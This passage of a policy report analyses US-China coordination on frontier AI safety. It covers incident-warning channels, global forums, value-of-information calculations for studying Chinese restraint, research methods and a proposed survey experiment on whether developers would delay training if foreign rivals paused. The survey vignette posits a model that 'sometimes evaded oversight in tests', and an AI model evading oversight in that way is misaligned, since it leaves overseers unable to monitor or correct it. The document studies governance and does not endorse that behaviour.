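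Critics and supporters could agree on how to judge the channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key measure of success was whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements. One test would be whether, by 30 June 2027, the two governments have named the offices that will send and receive warnings, published at least a broad definition of an incident and held one exercise. If they have done none of this, then regardless of what the leaders say at their summits, the critics will have been right about this round.

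### Wider forums

The United States and China lead in frontier AI, so a bilateral channel covers most of the developers whose models could cause a serious incident. But it does little for people in other countries whom those models might harm. For example, the September agreement would not require anyone to tell Australia about the breach of its health portal.

On 6–7 July 2026, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the first meeting of all its members on the subject. Participants sent in more than 1,500 submissions. Graylin reports that most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked capacity building (help with skills, data and computing power) first. A negotiator who wants global rules on loss of control over AI would therefore have to offer many governments something else in return.

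China has built an organisation around that demand. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 16 July. It is based in Shanghai, and no major Western democracy is among its founders. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. Graylin thinks China intends the organisation to compete with the UN's efforts, although its programme closely resembles what the UN has proposed. Membership is weak evidence of a country's attitude to frontier risk, since a government might join for the training alone.

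The international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in 2024, brought together government bodies that know how to test models, but China was not a founding member. Asia Society finds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers at international meetings. Unofficial contacts have lasted longer than any official channel. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has run an AI dialogue with Brookings since October 2019, according to the center's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The participants can speak more freely than diplomats, but they cannot commit either government.

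Some Chinese participants want to connect these efforts. Several people told Graylin, without being asked, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the UN. Sun proposed extending the Lima understanding to Britain, France and Russia. Cai argued that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments that the United States had defined alone, and that AI governance must include developing countries. American and Chinese testers could partly answer her objection by writing an evaluation together before inviting others to use it. Working together would also show each side which dangers the other considers worth testing for.

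## Choosing research that would reduce the uncertainty

Research on another country's norms helps a forecaster or a government if some likely result would change the forecast or the decision. An official who would race to develop AI no matter what China did would gain nothing from even a perfect study of Chinese developers.

### What a study is worth

The assurance game shows how to calculate the value of information. Suppose country A faces the payoffs in that game and thinks there is a 60% chance that B will restrain its developers. A's expected payoff is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 from restraint and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 from racing, so A races.

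If A knew for certain what B would do, it would restrain when B restrains and race when B races. Its expected payoff would be 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2, which is 0.6 more than it would be without that knowledge. Now suppose a study is right 80% of the time, whether B would restrain or race.

| The study's finding | How often it occurs | Chance that B restrains, given the finding | A's best choice | Worth to A |
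|---|---|---|---|---|
| B will restrain | 56% | 86% | Restrain | 3.43 |
| B will race | 44% | 27% | Race | 2.27 |

The average with the study is 2.92, which is 0.32 higher than without it. That gain is 16% of the difference between a joint race and joint restraint. If that difference is mostly a lower risk of catastrophe, even an expensive study is worth the money.

A study that is right less than 57% of the time would not change A's choice, because even a favourable finding would leave A's estimate below the two-thirds that restraint requires. Whether a study can change the choice also depends on A's starting estimate. A study that is right 80% of the time can change it only if A starts between 33% and 89%. An adviser who starts at 25% would move to 57% after a favourable finding and still recommend racing. That finding would change a timeline forecast, however. In the earlier model of two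 countries and a three-year delay, A's expected gain from delaying would rise from 1.5 to 2.1 years.

A also loses twice as much if the study wrongly predicts restraint (getting 0 instead of 2) as if it wrongly predicts racing (getting 3 instead of 4). A should therefore be especially careful with methods that let B choose what to show.

### Eight kinds of research compared

The costs in this table are rough guesses in person-years (one researcher working full time for a year).

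| Research | Question it answers | Access needed | Cost | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure audit | Who publishes dangerous-capability tests? | Public documents | 1 | Favours companies that publish a lot |
| Repeated staff surveys | What do staff expect their employers to do? | Staff at each developer | 3 per round | Attracts people worried about safety |
| Interviews with officials | Who could order a delay, and why would they? | Introductions and travel | 2 | Officials repeat published policy |
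| Enforcement tracking | What have authorities made companies do? | Published decisions, local news | 1 a year | Misses private orders |
| Joint model testing | Which dangers does each side want to test for? | Models, computing, official approval | 5 or more | Each side prefers tests its models pass |
| Unofficial expert dialogues | Which arguments does each side accept? | Invitations and visas | 1 a year | The same few people attend |
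| Forecasting questions | How likely is a specific act by a set date? | Forecasters who know each country | Less than 1 | Favours acts that are easy to confirm |
| Verification research | What cheating could inspectors detect? | Engineers, chips, data centres | 10 or more | Researchers may try only easy ways to cheat |

A disclosure audit would take each developer's most capable model in every country and record which test results were public on launch day and 90 days later. This would add the American comparison that SemiAnalysis's count lacks. The closest existing work is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), whose 35-question company survey asks about financial ties to outside evaluators. But the index also gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence development, which is a political position and should not count in an audit of testing.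 Auditors could record the publisher, title, date and web address of their evidence, as the World Internet Conference's researchers did. They would have less earlier work to build on in China, because research on frontier safety policies has focused mostly on Western companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

**Staff surveys.** The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports employees who want to report risks, is anonymously surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not at any Chinese developer. Surveys also need enough respondents. METR noted that Anthropic had based a judgement about one model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In a random sample that small, a result of 50% could be wrong by about 25 percentage points by chance alone.

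Relying on volunteers can also bias a survey. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories, shows 1,134 named or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. A survey that recruited from this list would consist mainly of employees of these two companies, and only of people who already supported building such tools.

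Interviews with officials work best when the questions are about procedure. "Who would have to sign an order to delay a release?" is more useful than "Do you worry about losing control of AI?" because it has a factual answer, while the second question invites a slogan. Even good interviews cover few people. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a professor from China said that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented" and that people on the social network Weibo thought an intelligence explosion was years away. That is one person's impression of a whole industry, and the paper calls its international comparisons speculative.

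A tracker of enforcement actions would turn the few known interventions, such as the reversal of the Manus sale, into a continuous record. The World Internet Conference has already looked for such actions since January 2024, but it recorded only whether a country had any, so a country with one fine could count the same as a country with fifty. A tracker should keep the conference's distinction between formal decisions and less formal steps, such as investigations and meetings between regulators and companies, because a private meeting may restrain a company without producing a public order.

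Laboratories in the United States and China could run the same tests on the same open-weight models without anyone handing over secret weights. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, who chairs a new Chinese standards group on AI safety, suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Academics could begin before governments agree. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) found significant academic cooperation on AI between the two countries, and some between companies, despite limited cooperation between the governments. The most useful result for a forecaster might be the list of tests each side proposed or refused.

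**Unofficial dialogues.** *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises what researchers from around the world agree on. It acknowledges that better technical tools do little by themselves to spread good practice or improve governance. A consensus text also leaves out whatever any participant refused to accept, which may be what a forecaster most needs to know. Organisers of unofficial dialogues could ask participants to privately estimate, before and after each meeting, how likely their own country's developers are to delay a model, and then publish the averages.

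**Forecasting questions** produce little new evidence, but they show whose judgement to trust. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance that a leading Chinese developer will announce a safety delay by June 2027, and another gives 5%. They score 0.49 and 0.90 if it happens, and 0.09 and 0.0025 if it doesn't. One question is too few to compare forecasters, but 50 could show whether people who read Chinese sources predict what Chinese companies will do better than people who don't.

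Research on verification could change A's decision without telling A anything about B's wishes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the question of how governments could monitor known computing resources to make sure nobody uses them to violate a halt. With a 60% chance that B restrains, and inspectors who catch half of all cheating in time, restraint is worth 2.8 to A and racing is still worth 2.6. Verification therefore adds 0.2 to the value of A's best option, even if it does not deter B from cheating. If A has inspections, the study that is right 80% of the time adds another 0.2, compared with 0.32 without them, because a mistake would do less harm.

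Based on those numbers, the study is the better choice if A can fund only one. But the next change in Chinese policy may make its finding outdated, while inspections would keep working.

### What already exists

Concordia AI does the most regular monitoring of Chinese AI safety for foreign readers. The 2024 edition of its yearly report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety and named 11 key research groups. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Tse said that a later edition had found about 31 groups. The 11 had written a substantial portion of the papers, whereas a group needed to have published only a few to be among the 31, so the two counts don't show that the field nearly tripled.

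Wagner and Lindblad announced the 2026 edition of the yearly report in July, and Concordia published four shorter briefs between 10 September and 29 October. The briefs are more useful for a question about the next few months.

Concordia also works with the organisations it watches. Tse said it advises government bodies, takes part in national standards committees and helps leading Chinese labs write safety frameworks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, lists five Concordia staff and three from Z.ai as contributors. Working closely with developers probably helps Concordia learn things that outsiders miss, but could make it reluctant to criticise them. A second group could check for this by scoring a sample of the same companies without seeing Concordia's results.

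Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter translates Chinese writing on AI, including a CAICT report on safety governance (*ChinAI #343*). *ChinAI #351* explains that readers pay what they like and help choose what he translates. No single funder can steer the project, but the selection reflects what English-speaking readers already find interesting. A dull notice from an industry regulator might never get enough votes to be translated, even if it were more important.

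The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on experts from many countries, including Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng. It gives governments a common account of what AI can do and which risks have good evidence behind them. It is less useful for predicting how any one government would respond.

### Who is missing

Chinese readers have some comparable work on the United States, but it seems much thinner. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) summarises that report for a Fudan University centre. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes the US standards agency's voluntary risk framework and American support for joint testing. It also criticises unnamed countries for using export controls for strategic advantage. A Chinese reader could learn from it what Washington has published, but not whether Anthropic's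 safety staff can stop a training run.

There seems to be no regular Chinese-language report on American developers, state laws and enforcement to match Concordia's work on China. Many Chinese researchers read English, so an explanation of which American bodies can compel which companies would help them more than translation. Such a report would also serve American interests, since Chinese officials are more likely to favour restraint if they expect it from Americans.

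The most serious gap is in what outsiders know about staff opinion inside Chinese developers. Among American companies, xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, so outsiders know least about some of the companies whose restraint is most doubtful. The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries omits military laboratories and includes only three countries from the World Bank's two lowest income groups. Those three have little influence on frontier training today, but countries like them could matter if developers looked for somewhere to avoid stricter rules.

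### What could go wrong

Funders may want a particular answer. A defence contractor benefits from evidence that China will race to develop AI, and a group that promotes dialogue benefits from evidence that China will cooperate. Registering the method before collecting data makes it harder to shape the result, especially if researchers who expect different answers design the study together.

People who answer researchers' questions also take risks. China Media Project (2025) argues that the party's goals for AI severely constrain individual Chinese companies and scientists. An engineer could endanger their career by describing an unpublished official order. American staff have reasons for caution too. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from speaking ill of the company. Researchers should avoid collecting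 names where they can, and should not publish results for groups so small that a person could be identified.

Travel and data rules limit who can do the research. China requires foreign organisations to conduct surveys through licensed domestic agencies and to get approval for social surveys, so officials could refuse a study or remove questions. Visitors also meet a selected group of people. The Asia Society contributors who reported from Shanghai in July were there for a conference, where they were more likely to meet people interested in international exchange than engineers preparing a release.

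Findings also go out of date quickly. In July the Future of Life Institute wrote that Z.ai had no published safety framework, and by November Z.ai staff had co-written one. A survey that takes six months would finish too late to inform a decision about a training run planned for January. For decisions it must make soon, a government should use forecasting questions and existing records, and save surveys for choices it will face repeatedly.

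Some findings could make a race more dangerous, particularly findings that show rivals they are nearly level. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) complicates this warning by modeling what would happen if every lab published all its capability findings at once. Each lab's research would then move every lab forward, and none could leave the others to bear part of the added danger. Real developers share only some of what they know, so researchers who study norms should still avoid asking about unreleased models.

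### A study of whether Chinese developers would follow

The following study could test whether Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did. It uses a survey experiment because nobody can arrange a long American slowdown to observe the response.

Researchers would survey 240 people who plan, train, test or release frontier models. Half would come from Chinese companies, with 20 each from Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. The other half would come from American companies, with 24 each from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. At most a quarter of the people from each company could work on safety, so that those who worry most did not dominate the sample. A Chinese university would seek approval for the survey, recruit through alumni networks and lists of conference authors, and delete contact details after confirming where people worked.

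It is possible to recruit at least students in Beijing. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University about AI risk. Engineers would be harder to reach and have more to lose, so the researchers should try the questions on about 20 of them first.

**Instrument.** Everyone would read about an unnamed leading developer in their own country. It is about to start its largest training run, although its last model sometimes evaded oversight in tests. It has enough chips, and its nearest domestic rival is two months behind. A computer would then randomly assign one of two endings:

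- The leading foreign developers are training at full speed.
- The leading foreign developers have stopped large training runs for six months, and outside inspectors have confirmed it.

Respondents would estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the company would postpone its run by at least three months, and how many months it would wait. The story keeps the domestic rival's position fixed because *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that opponents' behaviour and fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe choices, along with people's willingness to take risks.

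Random assignment removes much of the bias that affects comparisons between countries. If Chinese engineers tend to give high numbers, they will do so for both endings, and the difference between them will stay about the same. Random assignment won't remove a bias that affects only one ending. For example, some Chinese respondents may hesitate to say that a Chinese company would follow an American example, which would make the measured effect too small.

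If 60 people in each country read each ending, and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference would have a margin of error of about nine points. The study could therefore detect a large effect of foreign restraint but easily miss a small one.

Before the first interview, the researchers would publish two predictions in Chinese and English. The first is that Chinese respondents who read about the foreign pause will put the chance of delay at least 15 percentage points higher than those who do not. The second is that respondents who read about the pause will expect, on average, a delay of more than one month but less than five. The second prediction comes from the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, in which rivals respond to one lab slowing down by slowing down less than it does. An average near zero or near six months would count against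 applying that model here.

The researchers would also publish how likely they thought each result was if Chinese developers would show restraint and if they would not, so that readers could work out how much each result should change their estimate. The table applies Bayes' rule to two starting estimates, using invented likelihoods.

| Rise in the chance of delay | Likelihood if they would restrain | Likelihood if they would not | Estimate that started at 60% | Estimate that started at 25% |
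|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points or more | 60% | 15% | 86% | 57% |
| 5 to 15 points | 30% | 35% | 56% | 22% |
| Less than 5 points | 10% | 50% | 23% | 6% |

A government that starts at 60% would switch from racing to restraint only if that figure rose by 15 points or more. The study would raise its expected payoff from 2.6 to 2.84. A government that starts at 25% would race after any of the three results, though its forecasters would still have good reason to want the answer.

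The likelihoods are the weakest part of the design. Engineers may not know what their bosses would do, and a hypothetical foreign pause cannot reproduce the pressure of a real one. The researchers could test what the staff know by asking them for the probability that any of the six Chinese developers will announce a safety delay within six months. If outside forecasters predict this better than the staff do, the researchers should give the staff's answers less weight in the next round.

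The American half would help Chinese readers judge the reverse: whether Chinese restraint would lead Americans to show restraint too. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a slowdown, but only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped together on verifiable terms. If a confirmed Chinese pause hardly changed American answers, an analyst in Beijing would have reason to doubt that Chinese restraint would be enough.

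The researchers would repeat the survey every six months with new respondents and the same wording. They would set the publication date in advance so that no government or company could suppress an unwelcome result, and release only national averages so that none could identify respondents from their answers.
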